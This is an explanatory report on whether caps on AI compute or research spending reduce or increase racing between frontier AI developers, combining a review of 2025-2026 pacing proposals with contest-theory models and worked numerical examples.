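# How caps on compute or research spending affect racing between AI developers

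## Spending caps, racing and contest models

A cap on compute or research spending limits what an AI developer may put into building stronger models. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity a developer uses, and by extension the amount of calculation they perform. Training the most capable models, called frontier models, takes thousands of specialised chips, and a company that expects its rivals to buy more chips has a reason to buy more itself. Supporters of a cap hope to remove that reason, since no company would need to exceed the cap to keep up with rivals who are also bound by it. Economists have long studied such caps in other settings, such as political lobbying, and have found that the same cap lowers rivals' total spending in some economic models and raises it in others.

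In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, in which AI systems help to build their successors, according to the think tank IFP. In September, the head of the AI company Anthropic also used the term, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI now helps to make the next generation of AI, and that developers had to slow down. But pacing is a broader idea than capping, and some of the best-known pacing proposals would not cap compute or spending.

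### What a cap can limit

The simplest quantity to limit is the computation that goes into one model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. It is harder to decide which operations count toward which model. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants a limit of this kind, and Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* (2025) set out his way of counting. He includes every computation that could have changed the result: preparing the data, the main training, and any later fine-tuning. For a distilled model, which is a small model trained on the outputs of a larger one, he also adds the larger model's count. He excludes trial models that people inspected and threw away, so a company could keep each finished model under the limit and still run as many discarded experiments as it can pay for.

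A limit on total research compute would close this gap, because it covers all the chip time that a company uses for experiments, failed runs and training. Regulators could set the limit as an absolute amount or as a share of the compute that the company owns. If one company has a million chips and another has 200,000, a rule that lets each use 5 percent for research allows them 50,000 and 10,000, which preserves the bigger company's five-to-one advantage. An absolute limit of 10,000 research chips gives both the same allowance. Under the percentage rule, a company that doubles its chips also doubles its research allowance. Contest models are sensitive to how alike the rivals are, so these two kinds of compute cap could have quite different effects on racing.

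A cap on research budgets would cover salaries and data as well as chips, and it is the kind of cap that economists mostly model. Hardly anyone proposes one for AI. *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, lists eight things that a rule could act on, including the division of compute between uses, the supply of chips, the human researchers, the public release of models and the use of AI to automate research. A company's research budget is not on the list. Economists' results on spending caps therefore apply to compute caps only to the extent that a company cannot make up for the missing compute by buying something else.

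Caps can also be rigid or flexible. A developer cannot exceed a rigid cap but can exceed a flexible one at extra cost, for example by paying a tax or a fine. Some schemes mix the two. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes a provision for consumer chips in the AI Futures Project's international plan, under which governments might introduce cap-and-trade if production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level. Cap-and-trade sets a rigid total but lets holders buy and sell permits, so a buyer can exceed its own allowance by paying another holder to stay below theirs.

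### Caps and thresholds

People often confuse a cap, which forbids going above a set level, with a threshold, above which legal duties begin. Aguirre proposes both in *Chapter 8* of the same work. The threshold would require developers to report the computation behind any model above 10²⁵ FLOP, or any model running faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The cap would forbid models above 10²⁷ FLOP or 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A model of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore be legal but have to be reported, while a model of 10²⁸ FLOP would be illegal however careful its developer had been.

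The best-known laws that refer to training compute impose duties above a threshold but set no maximum. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk", and its developer must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties. Aguirre describes the 2023 US executive order, which a later administration rescinded, as requiring registration above 10²⁶ FLOP. Such laws add some costs for large developers but let those that comply keep increasing their training compute, so how AI companies have behaved under them is poor evidence of how they would behave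 under a cap.

### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

Andrea Miotti and a co-author drafted *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap* in 2023. The strictest of the recent proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers fear that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would lead to human extinction if developers built it with anything like today's methods. MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would prohibit every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Scher and colleagues call both figures thresholds,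 but the upper one is a cap in the sense used here. By their estimates, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the agreement would prohibit training either model again.

To make the ceiling checkable, the agreement also bans clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about half a million dollars in 2025. A rough calculation shows why the limit is so low. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40 percent of that speed, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only 18 days to reach 10²².

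Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is a thousand times higher and has a narrower purpose, which is to block a runaway to superintelligence. He concedes that a compute limit, unless it is quite low, is unlikely to prevent general AI powerful enough to disrupt society, and he relies on legal liability and licensing for that. He adds that the limit might have to come down as algorithms improve. A cap this high restrains only the few developers who come near it, so any effect on racing would be among them.

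*How to pace the US frontier* offers four options, two of which are caps. The stricter cap is a temporary pause, during which companies could be required to spend all their compute on inference, running finished models for paying outside customers. The milder one requires companies to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research that they publish, which caps capability research at 5 percent. Companies must publish the safety research because a regulator would find it very difficult to distinguish from capability research. If a company counted capability work as safety research, it would pay for the work alone but share the benefit with all its competitors. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety minimum of about 5 percent and have the government adjust the percentages as it measured how fast capabilities were rising.

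The remaining two options put no ceiling on spending or compute. One would let companies use an AI model in their research only if it had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. The other would set a maximum level of risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as estimated by outside assessors. A monthly risk like this is a hazard, the chance that a disaster happens in a given period if it has not happened already. Hazards accumulate, and the economist Li Gan calculates in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) that 1 percent a month comes to about 11 percent over a year. The AI Futures Project thinks the risk ceiling would be the best regime if assessors could run it competently. It argues that a cap set at a constant share of compute causes most of its delay while models are still fairly weak, before the dangerous period. The Project therefore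 treats its own share cap as a substitute for a risk ceiling, which would be better but harder to operate.

The same group, AI Futures Project, published its international plan, *AI 2040*, a month earlier (July 2026). The plan is a recommended scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Gan's summary, the two governments make a deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips, and training takes place only in audited clusters. The governments freeze capability, and they control compute largely to verify the freeze.

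In September Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators with an employee's access to each company; coordination among companies in democratic countries, including "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress"; and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. His summary of these steps gives no figure for compute or spending, and he writes that pacing does not mean halting training. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation based on five principles, one of them "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", the loop in which AI systems build better AI systems. He also reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. A speed limit could be a compute cap, but it need not be. The nine-month rule, for example, would slow the same loop while leaving every company free to buy and use as many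 chips as it liked. Amodei still considers a stop or a pause both infeasible and undesirable. Among the recent proposals, only those of MIRI, Aguirre and the AI Futures Project contain caps in the strict sense, and their ceilings for a single model differ by a factor of a thousand.

### Four ways to measure racing

"Racing" is also a loose term. It can mean how much developers spend in total, how fast the frontier advances, how much effort competition draws away from safety, or how many companies are seriously in contention. These need not rise and fall together, though people tend to assume they do.

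The AI Futures Project's two floors make a good test case, with some numbers from Gan. He assumes that a company at full speed gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research and 5 percent to safety. He also assumes that a company's compute doubles every six months and that, for a model of given ability, the pace of progress rises with the square root of research compute:

pace ∝ √(research share × total compute)

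With the floors in place, the research share drops from 50 percent to 5, a tenfold cut that slows the pace by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. If safety work spills over into capabilities by the equivalent of another 5 percent, as the Project expects, the cut is fivefold and the pace slows by a factor of about 2.2. The safety share rises from 5 percent to 25. Racing therefore eases a great deal, as measured by the speed of the frontier and the effort left for safety.

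Total spending may rise. The rule doesn't limit how many chips a company buys, and customers still pay for most of them. The research allowance is a share of a company's compute, so a company that wants more research compute has another reason to build data centres. If compute kept doubling every six months, 5 percent of the enlarged stock would equal the original research compute after about twenty months. The number of contenders could also rise, because followers the rule doesn't cover would gain on leaders that have slowed down. Whether the floors reduce racing therefore depends on how racing is measured.

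Economic theory is awkward to apply to AI racing because different models measure different things. Most contest models predict total spending. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, define racing by speed. In their model, each of two companies picks a rate of development between zero (a pause) and one (full speed), and development has no direct cost. A proof that a cap raises total spending therefore needs a further argument to show that the frontier moves faster or that anyone neglects safety.

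### Contests, equilibrium and information

In economics a contest is a game in which rivals spend resources to win a prize and do not get the spending back if they lose. Take two companies and a prize worth 100 to each of them. In an all-pay auction, whoever spends most wins for certain and everyone pays. If one company spends 40 and the other 39, the winner is 60 better off and the loser is 39 worse off, all because of a difference of one. A lottery contest works more like a raffle, where spending buys tickets. In the simplest version a company's chance of winning is its own spending divided by everybody's:

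p₁ = x₁ / (x₁ + x₂)

In the raffle, spending 40 against a rival's 39 gives the bigger spender a 50.6 percent chance of winning, and spending 60 against 20 gives it 75 percent. A tiny lead therefore barely changes the odds, whereas in the auction it is enough to win. The auction is close to what people assume when they think the first company to reach some level of AI will take the whole market, or more than the market. People who expect several companies to go on selling similar products are assuming a milder contest, in which a small lead matters less.

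To predict what rivals will do, theorists look for an equilibrium, which is a set of plans, one for each rival, in which no rival could do better by changing only its own plan. An equilibrium can be a bad outcome. For example, two companies racing as fast as they can may be in equilibrium if neither would gain by slowing down alone.

In an all-pay auction between two equal rivals, the equilibrium is for each company to choose its spending at random within a range, so that the other cannot exploit the pattern. No pair of fixed amounts is an equilibrium. If both spend 40, either would gain by spending 41. The bidding climbs until one company would do better to drop out and spend nothing, but then the other could win with a token sum, which gives the first a reason to return. Real companies do not set their budgets at random, so the result is often read to mean that neither can predict exactly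 what the other will spend. When economists report that a cap lowers or raises total spending in such a model, they mean the average over these random choices.

The models so far assume that each company knows what the prize is worth to the other. Under incomplete information, each company knows its own strength or valuation, which economists call its type, but only the probabilities of its rivals' types. For example, a company might think its competitor is equally likely to value the prize at 50 or at 150, and it has to choose a budget that takes both possibilities into account. Frontier AI companies have this kind of private information, since their best internal models can be ahead of anything the public has seen. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by letting a capability stay hidden for a fixed time until the company deploys it.

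The effect of a cap also depends on costs and starting positions. A cost is convex when each further unit of effort costs more than the last, as it might for a company that has already hired the most suitable researchers and taken the cheapest electricity. Rivals also seldom start from equal positions. A laggard that expects the leader to outspend it may spend little, which economists call discouragement, and the leader can then win while spending less. A cap limits the leader's spending and may give the laggard a reason to try again, so under some conditions it can increase their combined spending.

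### Five views of what a cap would do

The simplest view is that a cap reduces racing. Aguirre, Scher and colleagues, and the AI Futures Project all rely on some form of it. In their view, no company can easily stop alone, but a limit on everyone would let all of them slow down.

The opposing view is that a cap can increase racing. It comes from contest theory, mainly from the economists Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale, who analysed limits on political lobbying in 1998.

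Another view is that a cap mostly moves competition to inputs it does not cover. Advocates of caps take this possibility seriously. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms because better algorithms could raise capabilities without larger training runs, and Aguirre expects compute limits to become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper.

Other economists give less weight to the cap than to how much rivals can see of each other's progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, mutual restraint becomes harder to sustain the longer new capabilities stay hidden. In Gan's model, an agreement lasts only as long as each side would still have time to respond to a secret advance by the other.

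The last view is that if a cap binds only one country, its rivals will press ahead. Fudenberg and Koh attribute versions of this argument to the investor Marc Andreessen, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen. Amodei shares enough of the worry to insist on keeping export controls against China. The AI Futures Project, however, holds that the United States has enough of a lead to slow down on its own for a limited time.

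## The case that a cap reduces racing

The common-sense argument for a cap is that limiting what each developer can spend should lower the total. Contest theory supports this in one important case. When rivals in an all-pay auction look alike beforehand and are unsure how much the others want to win, a cap on bids lowers average spending, and a tighter cap lowers it further.

In *Bid Costs and Endogenous Bid Caps*, Gavious, Moldovanu and Sela (2002) studied whether a cap could help a contest organiser who wants the highest possible average bid. In their model, rivals compete under incomplete information. If costs are linear (each unit of effort costs the same) or concave (each further unit costs less than the last), a cap never raises the average bid, however many rivals there are. For a regulator who wants to lower the average bid, this means that no cap will have the opposite effect.

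"Alike beforehand" means that every rival's value comes from the same probability distribution, though their actual values may be very different. Theorists then look for a symmetric equilibrium, in which all rivals follow the same rule for turning a value into a level of spending. *Bid Caps in Contests* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2016) points out that the value can also stand for ability, since a developer that pays half as much for the same work behaves like one that values the prize twice as highly.

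### Two developers with private values

A small example shows how this works. The numbers are a fresh calculation, using the equilibrium that Matejka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere (2002), in *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, derived independently of Gavious and colleagues. Two developers compete for a prize, and each one's value v is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Costs are linear, so effort and spending are the same thing. Without a cap, the equilibrium rule is

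spending = v²/2

To derive this, suppose the rival follows a rule under which spending rises with value. A developer with value v that spends what the rule sets for value w beats every rival whose value is below w, so it wins with probability w. Its expected profit is v × w minus that spending. For the rule to be an equilibrium, this profit must be highest at w = v, where a slightly higher w must add as much to spending as it adds to expected winnings, which is v per unit of w. Spending therefore rises with value at the rate v, and adding this up from zero gives v²/2. A developer with value 0.6 spends 0.18, and one with the highest possible value spends 0.5. Average spending is 1/6, or about 0.167.

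Now suppose a regulator caps spending at m. Developers with high values all spend exactly m, and if two of them meet, chance decides the winner. Call the lowest value at which a developer spends m the threshold, v*. Spending m beats every rival below v* and half of the others, so it wins with probability (1 + v*)/2. A developer right at the threshold must be indifferent between spending m and spending its old amount, v*²/2, which wins with probability v*:

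v* × (1 + v*)/2 − m = v* × v* − v*²/2

This simplifies to v* = 2m. Developers below the threshold spend what they did before, so the average is

average spending = v*³/6 + (1 − v*) × v*/2

The first term comes from developers below the threshold and the second from those at the cap. The slope of this average with respect to v* is (1 − v*)²/2, which is never negative, so tightening the cap lowers the average.

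| Cap | Share of types at the cap | Average spending per developer | Average for the higher spender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| 0.40 | 20% | 0.165 | 0.246 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.146 | 0.203 |
| 0.10 | 80% | 0.081 | 0.096 |

A loose cap has very little effect on average spending. A cap of 0.4, four-fifths of the highest uncapped spending, cuts the average by less than 1 percent, and even a cap of 0.25, half the highest, cuts it by only an eighth. To halve the average, the regulator has to set the cap at about a fifth of the highest uncapped level.

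The cap of 0.25 also makes some developers spend more. Without the cap, a developer with a value of 0.6 spends 0.18 and wins 60 percent of the time. It could win 80 percent of the time by spending 0.32, but the extra chance isn't worth the money. Under the cap, spending 0.25 is enough to tie with the strongest possible rival and win 75 percent of the time, which is worth the extra money. Developers with values between 0.5 and about 0.71, about a fifth of all types, all spend more for this reason. Those above 0.71 spend less than before, and those below 0.5 don't change. The increases add 0.014 to average spending, and the cuts subtract 0.035.

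The cuts are always larger because the cap makes winning cheaper for the developers who spend up to it. As a group, developers with values above 0.5 win 75 percent of the time with or without the cap. Without it, they bid against each other for the top places, and a developer with a value of 0.9 has to outspend rivals who want the prize almost as much. With it, a single price buys the whole jump in the chance of winning, and that price can't be more than the threshold developer, who has the lowest value in the group, is willing to pay. Average spending in the group therefore drops from 0.292 to 0.25. The argument doesn't depend on there being two developers or on values being evenly spread.

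### When each further step costs more

The argument does depend on measuring racing by what developers spend. If costs are convex, so that each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, a cap that lowers total spending can still raise total effort. A given sum buys the most effort when developers split it evenly, because then nobody pays for the most expensive units. A cap evens out their efforts. The top developers save a lot of money by doing slightly less, and the middling ones can do much more for a modest sum.

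Gavious and colleagues found that a cap raises average effort when costs are convex and there are many rivals, or when costs are strongly convex, however many rivals there are.

For the first of these, take ten developers with values evenly spread between 0 and 1, and let an effort of b cost b². This is also a new calculation. A developer with value v beats all nine rivals with probability v⁹. The same reasoning as before gives a cost of 0.9 × v¹⁰, and effort is the square root of that. The highest possible effort is 0.949, but the average is only about 0.158 because most developers expect to lose and hardly try. With a cap of 0.385, every developer with a value above roughly 0.6 sets its effort at the cap, and average effort rises to about 0.162. A developer right at the threshold raises its effort about fivefold.

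So the cap raises average effort, but only by 2 percent, which is close to the largest increase any cap can produce in this example. Caps below about 0.28 lower average effort. With the same quadratic costs but only two developers, every cap lowers average effort, and no cap raises it until there are about nine developers.

Other measures of racing move the opposite way in the ten-developer example. Average cost falls by 27 percent, from 0.082 to 0.060, and the highest effort among the developers falls from an average of 0.63 to 0.38. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) assumes that pace rises with the square root of research compute. Doubling the pace then takes four times the compute, which is a case of quadratic cost. On that assumption, this cap would leave the average developer moving slightly faster while the fastest one slowed by about two-fifths. People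 who worry about how soon someone reaches dangerous capabilities would probably count that as a success. Gan also measures speed, and in his illustrative model a common rule on research shares stretches the takeoff period for three companies from 18 months to 69.

An example from Olszewski and Siegel illustrates the case of strongly convex costs. A very large number of contestants compete for identical prizes, and there are enough prizes for half of them. Effort costs 1 per unit up to 0.25 and 4 per unit after that. Without a cap, the stronger half each put in 0.3125, which is just enough to keep the weaker half from putting in any effort. Average effort is about 0.156. Under a rigid cap of 0.25, the stronger contestants can no longer keep the others out. Two-thirds of all contestants now find it worthwhile to put in 0.25 for a chance at a prize, and average effort rises to 0.167.

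The cap also leaves everyone who competes under it better off, since strong contestants avoid the last stretch of effort, where costs are steep, and middling ones gain a chance at a prize. With linear costs, the same cap would have cut the average from 0.25 to 0.167. The exception therefore requires a rigid cap set near a point where costs turn steep. In large contests like this one, a flexible cap always lowers total effort.

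The published version of the paper, *Bid caps in large contests* (2019), shows that a rigid cap in a large contest always lowers total costs, even if total effort rises, which can happen when costs are convex. A regulator concerned with the money and chips that go into the race can therefore rely on this result more than one concerned with the research that comes out.

### Similar competition

Che and Gale found in 1998 that a cap can raise total spending, even with linear costs, when two unequal rivals know how much each values the prize. Gavious and colleagues found that it can't when those values are private. Olszewski and Siegel argue that private information doesn't explain why a cap works. They studied contests with many unequal contestants and many prizes, including some contests with no private information, and found that a cap still lowers total effort when costs are linear or concave.

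In Olszewski and Siegel's explanation, a cap's effect depends on whether rivals face similar competition. In a contest between one leader and one laggard, the leader faces a weak opponent and the laggard a strong one, which often discourages the laggard from spending anything. Once the cap falls to a certain level, it becomes worthwhile for the laggard to spend the full cap every time, and this sudden increase can exceed what the leader saves. With hundreds of contestants, everyone faces practically the same competition, so a slightly lower cap changes behaviour only slightly. Two developers who are alike beforehand and uncertain about each other are in a similar position, because each faces a rival drawn from the same distribution. Olszewski and Siegel prove the result for large contests, but they offer the comparison with small ones as an intuition.

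Sahuguet (2006), in *Caps in asymmetric all-pay auctions with incomplete information*, provides a good test of this explanation because he keeps the uncertainty but makes the rivals different. Each rival's value for winning is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, but one has a higher maximum, so both know who is likely to be stronger. Sahuguet proves that some cap then raises total spending. This fits Olszewski and Siegel's account and rules out the idea that uncertainty alone is enough for a cap to reduce spending.

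His proof shows that a rise exists but not how large it is. Putting numbers into his formulas gives a very small rise. If the stronger rival's maximum is twice the weaker one's, the best cap raises total spending by less than a thousandth of 1 percent. If it is eight times as high, the rise is about 0.1 percent. Other distributions might give larger effects, but in this example the conclusion that a cap doesn't increase spending is still almost true when the rivals are quite unequal, as long as they remain uncertain about each other.

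Results about contests with many competitors are of limited use for AI, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. The case for a cap has to rest on those companies being reasonably similar and uncertain about each other. Otherwise, a cap would reduce racing only by luck.

All-pay auctions leave no room for luck. Lottery contests do, and in them a cap lowers spending even when the rivals are unequal and know it. Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, shows that Che and Gale's perverse effect doesn't occur in such contests. Suppose the prize is worth 150 to a leader and 50 to a laggard. Without a cap, the leader spends about 28.1 and the laggard 9.4, for a total of 37.5. Under a cap of 20 the laggard does try harder and spends 11.6, but the total drops to 31.6. As long as the cap binds only the leader, the laggard's best reply brings the total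 to

total spending = √(laggard's value × leader's spending)

and so a cap that pulls the leader down must pull the total down too. If the cap is low enough to bind both of them, which here means below 12.5, the total is simply twice the cap.

Fu, Wu and Zhu (2023), in *Bid Caps in Noisy Contests*, reach a similar conclusion for contests with several players where luck plays a part. An organiser who wants to maximise total bids should set no cap, rigid or flexible. If success in AI research depends partly on luck, a regulator has less reason to fear that a cap will backfire by raising total spending.

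### What the regulator doesn't know

A government has to set a legal cap before it knows how much each company wants to win, and the law will probably stay in force while the companies' fortunes change. Matejka and colleagues build their analysis around this problem, distinguishing a cap's effect ex post, given how much each rival turns out to value winning, from its effect ex ante, averaged over all the values they might have had. They find that a lower cap can raise total spending ex post but always lowers it ex ante if costs are linear and the rivals are alike beforehand.

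In the two-developer example, a cap of 0.25 lowers average total spending from 0.333 to 0.292, but it raises the total for some pairs of values. If the values are 0.4 and 0.6, total spending without a cap is 0.26. Under the cap, the first developer still spends 0.08 but the second increases its spending to 0.25, so the total rises to 0.33. If the values are 0.6 and 0.9, the total falls from 0.585 to 0.5. Over all possible pairs of values, the cap raises total spending in about 29 percent of cases, lowers it in 46 percent and leaves it unchanged in the rest.

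This makes it hard to judge a cap by its results. There is only one AI industry, so a regulator will see one outcome, not the average. If the companies spent more after a cap, that could be one of the 29 percent of cases, and it wouldn't show that the cap was a bad choice given what the regulator knew at the time.

The result also holds when the companies know each other's values and only the government doesn't. Matejka and colleagues prove this for two rivals with values evenly spread between 0 and 1. They use Che and Gale's formulas for what such rivals spend and average over all the pairs the government might be facing. With a cap of 0.25, average total spending falls from about 0.278 to 0.251. The cap raises spending for about 7 percent of pairs, lowers it for 18 percent and makes no difference for the other 75 percent. A government that can't tell which kind of pair it faces should therefore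 still expect a cap to reduce spending. It can't rely on this average if it knows that one company is well ahead.

Matejka and colleagues go further and argue that the best cap is zero. With no spending allowed, the government awards the prize by lottery, which saves everything the rivals would have spent. But the prize no longer tends to go to whoever values it most. The saving outweighs this loss under a common condition on the distribution of values. In the two-developer example, the rivals' combined gain is 0.333 with no cap, 0.354 with a cap of 0.25 and 0.5 with a cap of zero.

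This part of their analysis doesn't carry over well to AI. A building permit or a licence exists whether or not anybody lobbies for it, so the lobbying is pure waste. AI research creates what the companies are competing for, and some of it benefits or endangers people outside the contest. Their measure of welfare counts only the rivals' gains and losses. The finding that a cap lowers expected spending doesn't depend on that measure.

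The theory's prediction depends on rivals playing the equilibrium, which Matejka and colleagues consider their strongest and most serious assumption. They doubt that it holds for many real lobbies, whose members are often poorly organised and leave the work to each other. An AI company with one chief executive and one budget is probably closer to the single decision-maker in the model. But the model also assumes that each company works out how its rivals will respond to the cap. The middling developer raises its spending only because it realises the strongest rivals can no longer outbid it. If middling companies didn't respond this way, the cap would lower spending by more than the theory predicts.

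Matejka and colleagues also assume that the rivals' values are independent, so a company learns nothing about its rival's value from its own. This seems doubtful for AI, where the companies are all trying to estimate much the same thing, the value of advanced AI. Chen (2019), in *On the effects of bid caps in all-pay auctions*, studies rivals whose private clues are related. A cap then increases competition in some ways, one of which is by easing the winner's curse, the tendency of the winner to be whoever overestimated the prize. If many rivals tie at the cap, winning is partly luck, so it is weaker evidence that the winner was too optimistic, and companies have less reason to hold back. Another effect comes from what a company can infer about its rivals' clues from its own. Chen finds that this effect reduces competition when the cap is fairly low and increases it when the cap is fairly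 high.

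## The case that a cap can increase racing

A cap can increase racing when one developer is clearly ahead and everyone knows it. In *Caps on Political Lobbying*, Che and Gale show that a cap can increase total spending in an all-pay auction between two unequal lobbyists. They add that limits on research and development spending could have the same effect and shorten the expected time to an innovation.

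### A leader and a laggard

Suppose the prize is worth 8 to the leader and 2 to the laggard. The laggard will never spend more than 2, so the leader could guarantee a win by spending slightly more than 2, for a profit of about 6. It does just as well on average by spending less and taking a small risk of losing. In equilibrium, the leader is equally likely to spend any amount between 0 and 2, so it spends 1 on average. The laggard spends nothing three-quarters of the time. Otherwise it is also equally likely to spend any amount between 0 and 2, so it spends 0.25 on average. Together they spend an average of 1.25.

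To check that this is an equilibrium, take any amount b between 0 and 2. If the laggard spends b, it beats the leader with probability b/2. The prize is worth 2 to it, so its expected winnings are b and it breaks even. If the leader spends b, it wins with probability 3/4 + b/8. Its expected winnings are 6 + b, so its profit is 6 whatever b is. Neither can gain by changing its plan. The laggard wins one time in eight. For a leader with value v₁ and a laggard with value v₂, the general formula is

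total spending without a cap = v₂ × (v₁ + v₂) / (2 × v₁)

The stronger the leader, the lower the total, because the laggard stays out more often.

A cap of 1.5 doesn't change these averages, because each company spends exactly 1.5 whenever it would otherwise have spent between 1 and 2, and 1.5 is the middle of that range. Any other cap between 1 and 2 also leaves the averages unchanged.

When the cap falls below 1, the outcome changes abruptly. Under a cap of 0.9, the laggard can spend 0.9 and be sure of at least a tie. An even chance at a prize worth 2 is worth 1, so the laggard expects a profit of at least 0.1 and competes every time. The leader also has to spend 0.9, because it would certainly lose if it spent less. Total spending is therefore 1.8, 44 percent more than without a cap.

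| Cap | Leader's average | Laggard's average | Total | Laggard's chance of winning | Average for the higher spender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 12.5% | 1.08 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 12.5% | 1.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 50% | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 50% | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 |

Each company spends the full cap whenever the cap is below 1, so total spending is twice the cap. The total is above 1.25 for caps between 0.625 and 1 and below 1.25 for lower caps.

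A regulator can't observe how much a company values winning, but it may know roughly what the leader used to spend. In the model, the leader's average without a cap is half the laggard's value, which is 1 in this example. The cap therefore raises total spending if it is between 62.5 and 100 percent of the leader's former average. The lower end depends on how unequal the rivals are but is never below 50 percent, so with two rivals, a cap below half the leader's former average always reduces total spending. Several of the AI proposals would cut that deeply. Gan's numbers for the AI Futures Project's floors imply a tenfold cut in research compute, and Scher and colleagues propose a limit below the compute used to train some existing models.

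The effect also needs a sizable gap between the rivals' values. If the leader's value were 2.5 instead of 8, total spending without a cap would be 1.8, and only caps between 0.9 and 1 would raise it, by at most 11 percent.

### Spending and speed

Che and Gale's remark about innovation depends on a further assumption about how spending turns into progress. If each unit of spending buys the same small chance of a breakthrough, the overall chance depends only on total spending, not on who spends it. Under that assumption, the cap of 0.9 would make a breakthrough 44 percent more likely in any short period.

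If the frontier's speed depends on how much the biggest spender spends, the same cap slows it. The higher spender's average spending falls from 1.08 to 0.90, and every cap that binds in this two-company auction lowers it. The cap would then waste more money while slowing the race. Rival AI companies probably repeat a lot of each other's work, which makes total spending a poor guide to speed, though they also learn from each other's results.

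Racing clearly increases when measured by the number of companies seriously in contention. Under the cap, the laggard always competes instead of a quarter of the time, and it wins half the time instead of one time in eight. Che and Gale count this as a loss because the prize more often goes to the rival that values it less, but they note that it can be a gain when private and social values differ. In AI, the change would be harmful if the laggard were the more reckless company and helpful if it were the more careful one.

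### More contenders

Without a cap, only the two companies that value the prize most spend anything, so a third company that values it at 1.5 stays out. Under a cap of 0.45, the third company enters, because a one-in-three chance at the prize is worth 0.5 to it. All three companies then spend 0.45, for a total of 1.35, compared with 1.25 without the cap. With only two companies, the capped total would have been 0.9.

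Che and Gale give a general rule. Rank the companies by value, so that vₖ is the value of the company in place k. There is an equilibrium in which the top k companies all spend the cap m, and the rest spend nothing, if

vₖ / k > m > vₖ₊₁ / (k + 1)

A tighter cap can therefore increase total spending after a looser one has reduced it. If three companies value the prize at 8, 2 and 1.5, a cap of 0.6 leaves room for only two of them, and they spend a total of 1.2. Lowering the cap to 0.45 brings in the third company and raises the total to 1.35. Once other companies can enter, cutting the leader's spending to less than half its former average no longer guarantees that the total will fall. With nine followers who all value the prize at close to 2, even a cap just under 0.2 would bring the total to nearly 2.

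A cap can at most double total spending. When k companies compete at the cap, each has a 1 in k chance of winning, and the weakest won't spend more than that chance is worth to it. Total spending therefore stays below what winning is worth to the second-strongest company, which is 2 in this example. Without a cap, total spending is always more than half that value.

An AI company that has given up on the frontier because it can't match the leader's data centres could well be in the third company's position. A low cap on compute would make it cheaper to compete for the prize, so a government that set one should expect new entrants and would have to count their spending too.

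### Ties and head starts

In Che and Gale's model, chance decides the winner if two companies spend the same amount. *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions* (Szech, 2015) shows that their result depends heavily on this assumption. If the leader wins every tie, any cap below the laggard's value lowers total spending. In the example, a cap of 0.9 would reduce it from 1.25 to about 0.75. When the leader spends up to the cap, the laggard can't win by matching it and isn't allowed to spend more, so the laggard competes even less than before. Its chance of winning falls to about 2.5 percent.

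A tie-breaking rule that favours the laggard has the opposite effect. If the leader wins only one tie in five and the cap is 1.6, both companies spend the full 1.6. Their total of 3.2 is the highest that any combination of cap and tie-breaking rule can produce with these values. Szech shows that when the leader is very strong, the combination that maximises spending yields four times the uncapped total, compared with twice when ties are broken by a coin toss.

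If two AI companies had equal research budgets, the one that started with a better model, better data or more customers would probably win. *Incumbency advantage and political campaign spending limits* (Pastine and Pastine, 2012) studies this kind of head start in elections. In its model, an incumbent begins with some goodwill among voters, and the challenger has to spend enough to overcome it. The candidates value the office equally, but one may find money easier to raise. A candidate who can raise money at a quarter of the cost behaves like one who values the prize four times as highly, so the example of 8 and 2 fits the model.

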